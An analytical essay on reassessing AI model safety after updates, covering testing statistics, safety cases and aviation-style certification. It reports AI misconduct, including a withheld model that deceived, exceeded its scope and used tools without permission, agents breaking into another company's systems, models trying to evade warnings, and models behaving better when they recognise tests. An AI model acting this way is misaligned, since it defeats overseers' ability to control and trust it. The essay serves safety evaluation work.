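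A developer can also fairly safely give a model the same high-risk rating as a related model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classes the whole family as High in cybersecurity, including Luna, the smallest member. When OpenAI tested the August versions, Luna fell below the High threshold on one of the two relevant tests and completed only 8 of 13 simulated network attacks, while Sol completed 10 of the 12 it attempted. OpenAI still kept Luna in the High class, with safeguards to match. If that was too cautious, some users will face unnecessary restrictions. But underrating a dangerous model would leave it with too little protection, so a developer should want much better evidence before it assumes a small model is safe because a related one tested well.

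### Version numbers and what they predict

Developers don't follow a rule that a release numbered 5.1 or 6.1 gets a short supplement and a release numbered 6 gets a full assessment.

Anthropic described Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of its most capable model yet, and gave them a complete system card. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of that card, puts its length at more than 200 pages. Anthropic published 22 pages for Opus 4.1, whose version number also rose by 0.1.

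OpenAI has used at least three formats to document models in the same family within two months. In September 2026, it covered GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in the appendix to GPT-6 Astra's card, then gave their October update a separate page, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). Later in October, it documented GPT-6.1 Terra in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which supplements the card of a different model with an earlier version number. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol got a full card, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), with a new assessment of biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement.

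The format matters less than which tests the developer ran, and a short addendum can contain many new results. Terra's addendum includes tests of jailbreaks, mental health, factual errors and whether the model respects warnings. But a supplement makes it harder to see which claims rest on new evidence, because the reader has to compare two documents. The older document may also change. In the three weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI corrected a set of health scores that came from a misconfigured test and updated some of its alignment tests. It then also published Astra's results on the updated tests. Without those results, nobody could have compared Astra fairly with later models.

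### Two models called GPT-6.1

In late September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, and the next day it released GPT-6.1 Sol. Both were updates of models it had launched the same month, and both were more capable than their predecessors, but their behaviour had changed in opposite directions.

GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set. According to Digital Trends, OpenAI also found problems with deception, and found that the model could continue a task or reach for outside tools without permission. Thanh Niên's *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the news agency AFP that the model fell short in respecting its scope and authority and in reporting its work to users.

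GPT-6.1 Sol improved on nearly everything that OpenAI reported:

| Test | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in the computer-use safety test | 17.4% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Attempts to get around warnings | 64.4% | 23.5% | 17.4% |

OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.1 Sol was more open about broken search tools and more likely to respect explicit restrictions. It said the model never tried to bypass an automated safety reviewer, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance* reports that GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra hadn't either.

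It is hard to see how anyone could have predicted from the outside whether an updated model would behave like its predecessor. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it described the model as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. If OpenAI had assumed that a point release would inherit this improvement, it would have shipped a model that lacked it. An inherited claim about GPT-6 Sol would also have been wrong, but in the harmless direction.

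The decision also counts against the most cynical view of developers' own testing, since OpenAI gave up a flagship release because of its own results. But OpenAI was under scrutiny at the time. In July its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and it had recently admitted that other agents had browsed US government websites without authorisation. A developer under less scrutiny might have weighed the same results differently.

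### Should every update get the full set of tests?

The best argument for light testing is that updates often make a model safer. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, the share of acceptable answers to its hardest prompts about sexual content involving minors rose from 82.9% to 99.1%, and the share for gore rose from 60.4% to 79.7%. If OpenAI had spent an extra month on a full assessment, people would have used the worse version for that month. Delaying GPT-6.1 Sol would likewise have left customers with an older model that tried to get around warnings in most test cases.

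Cost is a weaker reason for a company of OpenAI's size to limit retesting, but skilled testers' time is limited whatever the budget. If they spend three weeks confirming that a small update is as harmless as the last one, they can't spend those weeks inventing a test for a problem nobody has measured yet. After GPT-4o, inventing new tests looks more valuable.

A sceptic might reply that the argument from safety fixes shouldn't be taken too far, because a developer can often go back to the previous version. OpenAI did this after the sycophantic update, so it didn't have to rush out an untested repair. Fixes can also have side effects. Between the May and June updates of GPT-5.5 Instant, the score for self-harm on the standard test rose from 87.5% to 93.7%, while the score for hateful content fell from 100% to 96.5%. A quick route for safety fixes therefore still needs broad automated tests,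 though probably not a fresh trial with human participants.

The main argument against the present arrangement is that the developer decides almost everything. It judges whether the new model is "significantly" more capable and chooses the baseline and the tests, while having a large financial interest in the result. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that has passed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. It also requires a review, public or private, if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. The trust, which Anthropic briefs regularly on its risk analyses, must approve the choice of reviewers. About once a year, another organisation checks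 whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

Outside testers can reach different conclusions from the developer. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks and recorded about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as for GPT-5.6 Sol. But on 28 September, according to Thanh Niên, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra broke safety rules more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in its tests. The tests were different, so both results may be correct. Still, anyone who saw only OpenAI's figures would have believed that the new model behaved better in every respect.

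Small changes between versions can also add up, even when the developer acts in good faith. OpenAI tests its models with combinations of text and images that ask for hateful material, and measures how often the response is acceptable. Five successive versions in ChatGPT, from GPT-5.3 Instant to the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 99.8%, 99.7%, 99.4%, 99.2% and 98.6%. OpenAI found no significant difference between the last two versions. Over the whole series, however, the share of unacceptable responses rose sevenfold, from 0.2% to 1.4%.

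This could be chance, since such percentages may rest on very few failures. But a developer that compares each version only with the one before it will have trouble telling chance from a slow decline. OpenAI already prints the older scores in the same table, so it could compare each new model with the oldest version there as well as the latest, with almost no extra work.

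## How can an old safety claim be checked after a change?

A developer that wants to keep an old safety claim needs to work out which parts of the supporting argument depend on what it changed, then test those parts with enough trials to tell a real decline from chance.

### Tracing what depends on the change

A safety case helps with the tracing because it records which evidence supports which claim. In older industries, engineers maintain the safety case from the start of development until they scrap the system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises safety cases for advanced AI models because they focus on the moment of release.

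Software engineers have methods for updating only part of a safety case. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes one in which engineers follow links between the system and the argument, and mark each part of the argument as "reuse", "recheck" or "revise". *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) suggests that engineers estimate the effort needed to produce new evidence for each reopened claim, then set priorities by that effort and by how much safety depends on the claim. Automated tools would redo the easy checks, and people would review the critical ones.

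Suppose a developer claims that novices can't get meaningful help with cyberattacks from its chatbot. Its evidence is research on how attackers work, a trial in which novices attempted simulated attacks with the unfiltered model, and tests of a filter that blocks dangerous requests and answers. If the developer replaces the filter, it can reuse the research and the trial and only has to test the new filter. If it fine-tunes the model, it can reuse only the research, because the model may now be more helpful to novices and may word its answers in ways that the filter misses.

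Tracing therefore saves much less work after retraining than after a change to a separate component. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. An updated component may need only local checks if it still does what the other components rely on it to do, but a change to the boundary between components can invalidate several claims at once. Researchers still have to develop principled rules for telling these cases apart, which is especially hard for a language model because nobody can specify exactly what the rest of the system may rely on it to say.

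A developer can also write its original safety argument to allow for later changes. In an example from *Safety cases for frontier AI*, the developer allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, and for extra training up to about 10% of the pre-training compute. Beyond that, it must prepare a new safety case. Such a buffer is reasonable for claims about what a model can do but much less suitable for claims about how it tends to behave, because the training on insecure code changed a model's behavior with a tiny fraction of the compute that a 10% limit would allow.

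### Cannot, will be stopped, or would not

How much a change matters depends on what the developer has claimed. *Safety Cases* (2024) distinguishes inability arguments (the model can't cause a catastrophe), control arguments (it can't do so given the control measures) and trustworthiness arguments (it could do serious harm but behaves well). Developers will have to rely more on control and trustworthiness as models become more powerful. The same change can threaten one kind of claim and leave another intact:

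| Change | "It can't" | "Safeguards stop it" | "It isn't disposed to" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | At risk if the training adds relevant skills | At risk if the model's answers take new forms | At risk even if the data has nothing to do with the harm |
| New tools or longer reasoning | At risk | At risk if they offer a way around a filter | Old tests may not cover the new situations |
| New filter | Unaffected | At risk | Unaffected |
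| New jailbreak, same product | At risk if old tests missed abilities that the model had | At risk | At risk if the claim assumed that users couldn't override refusals |

Developers usually count trained refusals as safeguards, but refusals are part of the model's behaviour and depend on its weights, which fine-tuning changes. A developer that fine-tunes a model should therefore treat its refusals as more fragile than a separate filter.

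Inability claims also go out of date as developers improve their models. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on it. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they noted that the model card makes a related assumption. If a model stays below an alert threshold for a dangerous ability, Google DeepMind assumes that any model it develops before the next regular tests won't reach the dangerous level.

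This inherited safety claim has a time limit. The reviewers worried most that the developer was working to improve some of the abilities that would make the claim false. One of these is situational awareness, a model's understanding of what it is and its circumstances, which also makes a model more useful. The reviewers recommended that the safety case specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

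The reviewers also couldn't tell whether the safety case covered only the language model or its memory, tools and guardrails as well. Until the developer clarifies this, nobody can say whether adding a tool changes the system the claim covers.

New tests can't fix a safety argument that was weak from the start. Google DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need the stealth of a top human to cause severe harm. The reviewers replied that a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems in July 2024 without any stealth. If they are right, a new version could show no stealth ability in any test and still be dangerous.

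### How many trials does it take?

Suppose a developer runs 300 independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest failure rate that would still give such a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after $n$ trials without a failure is $3/n$.

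The trials have to be independent. Ten replies to each of 30 prompts are not 300 independent trials, because a model that handles a prompt safely once will probably do so again.

Testing alone can't show that risks are as low as safety engineers often aim for. *Safety cases for frontier AI* gives an example in which the developer must show that the chance of an event killing at least 1,000 people is below one in 10 million per year. By the rule of thumb, confirming this from experience alone would take 30 million years of operation without such an event.

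Comparing two versions takes many more trials than putting a limit on one. Suppose the old version fails 1% of the time and the new one 2%. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the increase, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. With the usual two-sided test, the number of trials needed for each version is about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[0.01 \times 0.99 + 0.02 \times 0.98\right]}{(0.02-0.01)^2} \approx 2{,}300.$$

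The 1.96 comes from the false alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With only 300 trials per version, the developer would expect three failures from the old version and six from the new, and would miss the increase more than four times out of five. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% would take about 23,500 trials per version, which is feasible for an automated test but not for a trial with human participants.

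### Why "no significant difference" isn't enough

A test that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* offers a template for arguing that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The supporting arguments include a controlled update process, continuous monitoring and "no statistically significant degradation" on safety tests. A developer could satisfy that last condition by running very few trials.

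A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the new version. As *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) explains, the tester first chooses a margin, the largest decline that would not matter in practice. The tester then assumes that the new version is worse by more than this margin, and the new version passes only if the data are inconsistent with that assumption.

Suppose each version fails three times in 300 trials, and the developer has chosen a margin of one percentage point. The observed difference is zero, but by a rough calculation its 95% upper limit is

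$$0 + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99}{300}} \approx 0.013.$$

The two results are identical, but the new version could still be 1.3 percentage points worse, so it doesn't pass. If both versions really fail 1% of the time, the developer needs about 1,200 trials of each for an 80% chance of passing. Under this test, running fewer trials makes it harder for the developer to keep its old claim.

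The choice of margin can decide the result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) examined how safety scores change when software organises a model's work into steps or divides it among several copies. It used a margin of two percentage points, as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to release. Only four of 12 comparisons met it. One kind of software had a statistically significant overall effect that was still within the margin. The same margin would be far too generous for a failure that happens 1% of the time, because the rate could almost triple without exceeding it.

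Developers should choose the margin before they see the results. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026), a comparison of compressed coding models, states that it chose its three-point margin afterwards. For two of the model sizes, one method gave a p-value of 0.041 and another 0.051, on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 threshold. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids the problem by reporting the tightest margin that its data support. A developer could do the same and publish the largest increase in failures that its tests can't rule out. Readers could then judge whether that increase is small enough.

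*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* also recommends non-inferiority tests, but it claims too much from its own case study. In a pilot on 200 invented government tenders, an AI model and a human reviewer disagreed 2.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for two humans. The paper concludes that the new process is clearly no worse. But if each tender counts as one agreement or disagreement, the gap is less than half a tender, and by the same rough calculation, the AI-human pair's disagreement rate could be about 2.6 percentage points higher than the human pair's.

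### Running both versions on the same prompts

A developer can learn more from each trial by giving both versions the same prompts and comparing their results on each prompt. Suppose both versions fail the same 20 prompts out of 1,000, the old version alone fails another eight, and the new version alone fails another 22. The old version then has 28 failures and the new version has 42. If the developer treats these as results from two unrelated sets of prompts, a difference this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

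McNemar's test uses only the 30 prompts on which the versions disagree. If the update made no difference overall, each of these is equally likely to favour either version. A split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 would then occur only about 1.6% of the time, so the same data now give much stronger evidence of a decline.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, applied a one-sided version of this test to models modified to run more efficiently. They could detect drops in accuracy as small as 0.3%. They calculated that ignoring the pairing overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2 in a typical case, where a model gets half the answers right and the two versions disagree on 10% of questions.

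The gain for safety tests depends on whether the two versions fail on the same prompts. In the earlier example of a rise from 1% to 2%, the developer would need only about 780 prompts if the new version failed every prompt the old one failed. If the failures were unrelated, the developer would still need about 2,300.

The developer should rerun the old version instead of relying on its published score. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) reports that different testing software can shift a score by more than five points. Running the old version twice is also worthwhile, because even an unchanged model can give different answers on different hardware.

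Kübler and colleagues also recommend removing questions on which the versions are unlikely to disagree. They cut one large test almost in half this way while keeping most of the useful questions. Removing questions is riskier for a fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning can change behaviour on unexpected subjects. The shortened test also no longer measures the model's overall failure rate.

Even a good paired test can miss an important change if developers compare only the total number of failures. A new version might stop failing on ten prompts about swearing and start failing on ten about explosives, leaving the total the same. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) reports a milder case from an experiment that added irrelevant text to test questions. The average score typically moved by less than one point, while scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven. Developers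 should therefore check which answers changed as well as how many.

### Can a few tests stand in for all of them?

Several studies have compared partial with full testing of models' general ability rather than their safety. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. They could predict a model's other scores from its scores on five well-chosen benchmarks, with a median error of 3.93 points. For 27 newly released models, the median error was 4.83 points when they used five known scores per model and otherwise only data from before its release.

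This is accurate enough to help a developer decide which tests to run first, but not to replace a safety test with a margin of one or two points, especially since half of the predictions had errors larger than the median error. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also caution that a predicted score can't show where a model fails, whereas running the test can.

Shortening each test has similar limits. *EffiEval* (2025) kept 5% of the questions in several benchmarks and still ranked models in nearly the same order. But a ranking doesn't show whether every model has become less safe, and a small sample of questions will probably miss rare failures. Tests chosen for older models may also work poorly for newer ones. In one collection of results, *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) found the results of new models harder to predict than those of randomly chosen models, whichever method it used to select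 the benchmarks.

### What more trials can't fix

A benchmark can't show that a new version is no more capable if the old version already scored near the maximum. If both versions answer 99 of 100 biology questions correctly, the new one may still be far better at work harder than anything in the test. The developer needs questions that the old version gets wrong, and for dangerous abilities these are expensive to write and check.

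Otherwise, the developer can assume that the model is dangerously capable. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes this approach in a sample policy, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). The developer checks the relevant benchmark scores of models that may already have reached a dangerous level of capability in biology. It presumes that any model with similar scores has reached that level too, unless better evidence, such as a laboratory study, suggests otherwise. The developer then has to give up the inability claim and show that its safeguards work.

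A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose the old and new versions both behave perfectly in tests they recognise. The old version recognises 10% of tests and misbehaves in 4% of the rest, so its measured failure rate is 3.6%. The new version recognises 50% of tests and misbehaves in 6% of the rest, so its measured rate is 3%. The new version is more dangerous in real use but looks safer in testing, and running more trials would not correct this. An update that improves situational awareness could plausibly have this effect.

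Finally, old tests find only failures that someone thought to test for, as OpenAI learned from the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. The statistical limits apply only to prompts like those in the test. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* illustrates this with an invented law firm whose lawyers review memos drafted by an AI system. After review, one of 200 memos on termination clauses has a serious defect, which puts the defect rate below 2.35% with 95% confidence. For memos on notice periods, 18 of 200 have a serious defect, although both subjects belong to employment law and the system is the same.

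The firm has no estimate for a later version of the system, even if the product keeps its name. METR's sample policy includes open-ended testing, in which testers explore the model without a fixed list of prompts and look for problems that no existing test covers. This can reveal a new kind of failure, but the developer still has to build a test to find out how common it is and whether the old version had it too.

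## Where does the comparison with aircraft hold, and where does it fail?

Two hypothetical updates show how differently the rules treat a changed AI model. In these examples, both companies sell in the EU and California, and the original model's developer has signed the Code of Practice. The FAA has no authority over language models, so the aviation rows in the tables are analogies.

### A developer improves its own model

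The developer's model took $10^{26}$ FLOP to train. The developer adds $10^{25}$ FLOP of reinforcement learning and gives the model access to the web.

| Rule | Who decides | What triggers reassessment | What may be reused | What must happen before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed product rule, by analogy | The authority | Web access invalidates an assumption behind the old tests | Evidence about unaffected areas; old tests that cover the new conditions | Meet the latest rules in all affected areas, barring exceptions, and get approval |
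| EU one-third test | Nobody | Nothing: the test covers only changes by other companies | Not relevant | Nothing |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | Nothing, unless the model is part of a high-risk system | Not relevant | Nothing |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | A material change in abilities and access | Parts of the old assessment that are "still appropriate" | Full assessment and updated report, but no approval |
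| California's SB 53 | The developer | Total computation passes $10^{26}$ operations | Left to the developer | Transparency report, published at release |
| Developers' own policies | The developer | A significant gain in ability, or a plausible chance of reaching a new danger level | Whatever the developer can justify | The tests in its policy |

Under aviation's rule, the web access would probably matter more than the extra training. The old tests assumed a model that could answer only from what it had learned. The model can now look things up, act on websites and read pages where someone has planted instructions for it. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee cites a new operating environment, such as icing conditions, as a change that could invalidate the assumptions used for certification.

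The Code of Practice leads to similar work, but only if the developer judges the change to be material.

If another company had made the same update, it would have stayed well below the EU's one-third threshold, and the rules for models would not normally have required it to assess the result.

### Another company fine-tunes the model for recruitment

A vendor of recruitment software fine-tunes the original model on past job applications, using $10^{20}$ FLOP. The model gets better at ranking applicants. It also refuses fewer requests for help with fraud and malware, but the vendor doesn't know this.

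| Rule | Who decides | What triggers reassessment | What may be reused | What must happen before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed product rule, by analogy | The authority | A new purpose, and old evidence about refusals that no longer holds | Evidence about areas that the vendor shows to be unaffected | Meet the latest rules in all affected areas, barring exceptions, and get approval |
| EU one-third test | The vendor, at first | Nothing: the threshold is about $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP | Not relevant | Nothing |
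| AI Act, high-risk systems | The vendor | A new intended purpose, recruitment | Evidence that still applies to the finished tool | The vendor's own conformity assessment, from 2 December 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | The original developer | Materially different use of its model, if it finds out | Parts of the old assessment that are "still appropriate" | Nothing |
| California's SB 53 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Probably nothing |
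| Developers' own policies | The vendor, if it has a policy | Whatever the policy says | Whatever the vendor can justify | Possibly nothing |

(California's law is unclear here only because of the round numbers. Even $10^{20}$ FLOP takes the total slightly above $10^{26}$, and it isn't obvious that one company's training should be added to another's.)

The vendor takes on duties because it chose to use the model for recruitment, and it would have the same duties if the model's refusals had stayed intact. A careful conformity assessment might reveal the weakened refusals, but it mainly examines how the tool treats applicants. If the vendor launches before 2 December 2027, it may never need that assessment. The original developer cannot know that the results of its refusal tests no longer apply to the product.

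A proposal by Williams and colleagues might miss this case too. It sketches duties for companies that modify an already regulated model and intentionally or knowingly make significant changes to its safeguards. The vendor neither intended nor knew of such a change. The duties would also apply to companies with other reasons to believe that the risk could have become unacceptable, such as a warning from the original developer against that kind of modification. Without a warning, a vendor that had tested only the ranking of applicants would probably see no such reason.

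Aviation's approach works best in this case. A company that modifies another manufacturer's aircraft needs a supplemental type certificate, the authority's approval of a change to a certified design. Under a similar rule, the vendor would have to show that the original findings about refusals still held, and a test would reveal that they didn't.

### What the rules have in common

The safe reference model in the Code of Practice and the proposed reference type design in aviation are both fixed, accepted versions used for comparison, but they serve opposite purposes. An aircraft manufacturer would measure how far a new version had moved from the reference, and would have to apply for a new type certificate if the difference was too great. An AI developer uses its reference to show that a new model is no more dangerous, which reduces the assessment work. The aviation proposal is also stricter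 about what can serve as a reference, since the Code accepts models from before July 2025 that never had a full assessment.

AI developers could copy the committee's rule for missing evidence. If a manufacturer wants the FAA to accept an older configuration as a reference, but the original evidence or test specimens no longer exist, the committee would make the manufacturer recreate it. An AI developer can avoid this problem by keeping the old weights, so that it can run new tests on the old model.

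Aircraft and AI models are most alike in that a failed assumption can require reassessment even if the product has hardly changed. The committee's examples include flying an aircraft without a crew and reducing the minimum number of crew members. A company makes a similar change when it lets a model act without a person checking each step. The Code requires a developer to list in advance the conditions that would undermine its argument. But aircraft manufacturers share published tables of examples, while each AI developer writes its own list, so two developers could treat the same change differently.

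Both fields also have trouble with many small changes. In an FAA example, a manufacturer wants to change its X-300 aircraft, which derives from the X-200, which in turn derives from the X-100. For one rule, on how well the structure tolerates damage, the X-300 is still held to the edition that the X-100 had to meet. The manufacturer must consider the two earlier changes together with the new one before deciding whether to move to a newer edition.

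An AI developer could keep the same kind of record. For each safety claim, it would note which version testers last examined and count every change since then. For OpenAI's August update of GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, the record would list the July version as the last one examined for the claim about AI self-improvement.

Aviation regulation is more developed than AI regulation for products that several companies modify. Two approved modifications may be incompatible because nobody expected an aircraft to have both. If combining them requires another major design change, the FAA evaluates that change under the same rule. The European Commission has no comparable procedure for a model that several companies fine-tune in turn.

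### Who has proposed aviation as a model?

Williams and colleagues make the comparison directly in an appendix on how other industries control modifications. They describe a company that designs winglets for an existing aircraft. To get a supplemental type certificate, the company must test how the winglets affect the whole aircraft, and the aviation authority's approval covers those effects as well as the winglets themselves. Williams and colleagues conclude that a modified AI model should also be evaluated as a whole, and that the scrutiny should match the change, with little or no oversight for minor updates and a full re-evaluation for major ones.

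Williams and colleagues' advice to evaluate the whole model is sound, but the two tiers simplify what aviation does. Most major changes to an aircraft don't lead to a full re-evaluation. Even after a significant change, the manufacturer has to show compliance again only for the change and the areas it affects. The FAA's tables for small aircraft normally class a switch to fly-by-wire, in which electronic signals replace mechanical links between the pilot and the control surfaces, as a significant change when made on its own. The manufacturer could therefore usually keep its type certificate, whereas Williams and colleagues suggest that a fundamental redesign of flight control software might require a new one.

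*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes an approval scheme for the most capable AI models, based mainly on aircraft type certification. A developer that planned to exceed a large compute threshold would need permission before training. During training, the regulator and the developer would agree on the requirements for release (the certification basis) and on experiments to test each one. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a card stating how the developer could legally deploy it, along with instructions for keeping it safe afterwards.

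The proposal relies partly on the assumption that there will be few models to regulate because dangerous capabilities are expensive to develop. That assumption was more convincing in 2024. Developers now release versions of the same model weeks apart, so a regulator would face many more versions than models. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that a compute threshold may not filter out safe models. The recruitment example shows the opposite problem, because any threshold high enough to exempt ordinary fine-tuning would also exempt the vendor.

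### Can anyone tell where a change stops?

Engineers can usually identify parts of an aircraft that a change doesn't affect. If a manufacturer upgrades the whole flight deck, the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee would have it reassess all the instrument displays under the latest safety rule, but not the landing gear, which plays no part in the hazards that the displays could cause. The recruitment vendor can't assume that fine-tuning on job applications left its model's refusals of malware requests unchanged, because Qi and colleagues found that training on everyday instructions weakened such refusals.

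The size of a change is also a better guide to its effects in aircraft than in AI models. The vendor modified the model using one millionth as much computation as the original training. One millionth of the weight of an 80-tonne airliner is 80 grams, and nobody would expect 80 grams of new trim to change how the aircraft handles.

A defender of the comparison can reply that aircraft software has distant effects too. A small software change that adds one cockpit alert may overload the pilots in an emergency, so the committee would have engineers examine how the whole cockpit works together. If a company installs a wireless access point, the affected area extends along the entire connected network, including any old flight-critical component that shares a data connection with the new equipment, because an attacker might move from one to the other. An area also counts as affected if engineers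 can't establish whether it is.

This shows that aviation's method can handle distant effects, but it doesn't make the method useful for fine-tuning. Testing a behaviour is still the only way to show that training hasn't changed it. Nearly everything would count as affected, so identifying the affected areas would save the developer hardly any work.

The rule on substantial changes would cause more trouble. Under the international authorities' stricter test, even the vendor's tiny training run might create a new product, because the vendor would have to re-evaluate nearly every finding. The committee's test depends on whether old evidence is still usable, but a developer that has to rerun its tests to find out will then have new results and hardly need the old ones.

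The objection is much weaker for changes that don't involve training, such as a new filter. Research may also weaken it for fine-tuning, since a reliable version of Zhang and colleagues' method for predicting the effects of fine-tuning could serve the same purpose as strain gauges on a fuselage.

Until then, medicine may be a better comparison for fine-tuned models. Williams and colleagues explain that the maker of a generic drug must show that the drug is equivalent to the original, and that regulators treat any departure from an approved medicine as potentially risky until someone shows it isn't. They suggest that a company could likewise be required to show that its modified model meets safety benchmarks, as the original did. The company could do this without first working out how far the effects of its training extend.

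### Who decides how serious a change is?

The FAA makes the final decision about an aircraft, while AI developers mostly classify their own changes, despite their financial interest in the answer.

This difference comes from the law, and a legislature could remove it by adopting something like the scheme in *Certified Safe*. It is also smaller than it looks. Aircraft manufacturers propose the classification themselves, and the FAA wrote its guidance partly for delegated organisations, companies it has authorised to do some of its certification work. The European Commission can already evaluate a model itself and demand changes, though an update doesn't need its approval before people use it.

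Speed is a harder problem, because certifying a change to an airliner can take more than five years, while AI updates may be only weeks apart. A regulator that took three months to approve each update would still be examining one version when the next was ready.

The FAA keeps its workload down by treating every minor change as not significant, without further analysis. An AI regulator would find this harder, because the amount of computation used for an update doesn't reveal the update's effects. It could instead approve a developer's tests and limits once, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for planned changes to medical software, and then check whether the developer had kept to them. It would still need to deal individually with updates that failed the tests or went beyond the limits.

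### Are there standards to be grandfathered from?

An aircraft can keep its old certification basis only because aviation has detailed, dated rules. Most rules for AI models are much less specific. The Code of Practice, for example, sets out how to assess systemic risks but leaves the developer to decide whether they are acceptable. If an updated model must meet "the latest standards", there may be few to apply. *Certified Safe* lists related difficulties for its own scheme in writing a complete list of requirements and designing reliable experiments to test them.

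*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that AI regulators lack a measuring instrument that aviation already has. It cites DO-178, the standard for aircraft software, as proof that regulators can set measurable safety thresholds for very complex systems. It reports that no recorded commercial crash has resulted from a failure in software certified under it.

That record depends on what counts as a software failure, since both 737 MAX accidents involved flight control software. Software can do exactly what its designers specified and still be dangerous if the specification is wrong. According to *Bounding the Black Box*, DO-178 also requires developers to show that a system will perform its intended function under all foreseeable conditions. Engineers can list these conditions for an altimeter, but they can hardly do so for a model that answers questions on any subject.

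Researchers who study AI on board aircraft have found that aviation's own methods fit it badly. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) explains that engineers develop machine learning systems through repeated rounds of training and testing, while aviation standards expect a documented sequence of stages. It also cites a review of certification methods that found none sufficient for every level of criticality. *A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation* (2025) similarly argues that traditional certification can't handle opaque, unpredictable technology. It adds that technical standards for AI were only just emerging, mainly for less critical uses such as route planning. If aviation authorities are still working out how to certify a neural network, AI regulators can't simply copy their rules.

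AI regulators could copy the way the FAA fills gaps in its rules with special conditions. The FAA asks for public comment on these conditions because it may reuse them for other aircraft, according to the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee. The committee also describes newer rules for small aircraft that set a safety objective and let the manufacturer propose a way to meet it. AI regulators could build up standards like this, one case at a time. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* mentions proposals to add more flexible development methods to aviation's process while keeping its certification requirements.

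The lack of standards hasn't prevented grandfathering in AI, as the EU's exemption for older high-risk systems shows.

### Can a model build up a service record?

A manufacturer can sometimes justify using an older rule by pointing to years of safe flying. To judge that record, the FAA considers flight hours and cycles. If a small aircraft flies too little to provide enough data, the FAA may also consider warranty claims, repairs, spare-part use and incident reports. Developers often replace a language model within months, which leaves little time to build a comparable record.

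A popular model gets far more use than an aircraft fleet does in the same time. US commercial aviation operates more than ten million flights a year, according to *Certified Safe*. A chatbot that handled 100 million conversations a day would reach ten million in less than two and a half hours, and a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would happen about ten times a day. A few weeks of use could therefore provide useful evidence about rare failures.

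Everyone hears about a plane crash, but a developer may not notice the harm its model does. Bad medical advice may do harm much later, and someone who gets help with a weapon won't report it. Ordinary use is also poor evidence of how a model would behave in new situations. For example, millions of harmless chats reveal very little about what it would do if it controlled laboratory equipment.

Retraining further weakens a model's record as evidence of safety, because that record was built with the old weights. An aircraft manufacturer can cite the experience of an existing fleet if the derivative aircraft shares the relevant design. A separate filter that the developer keeps from one version to the next can build up a longer record, though the developer would still have to test it with each new model.

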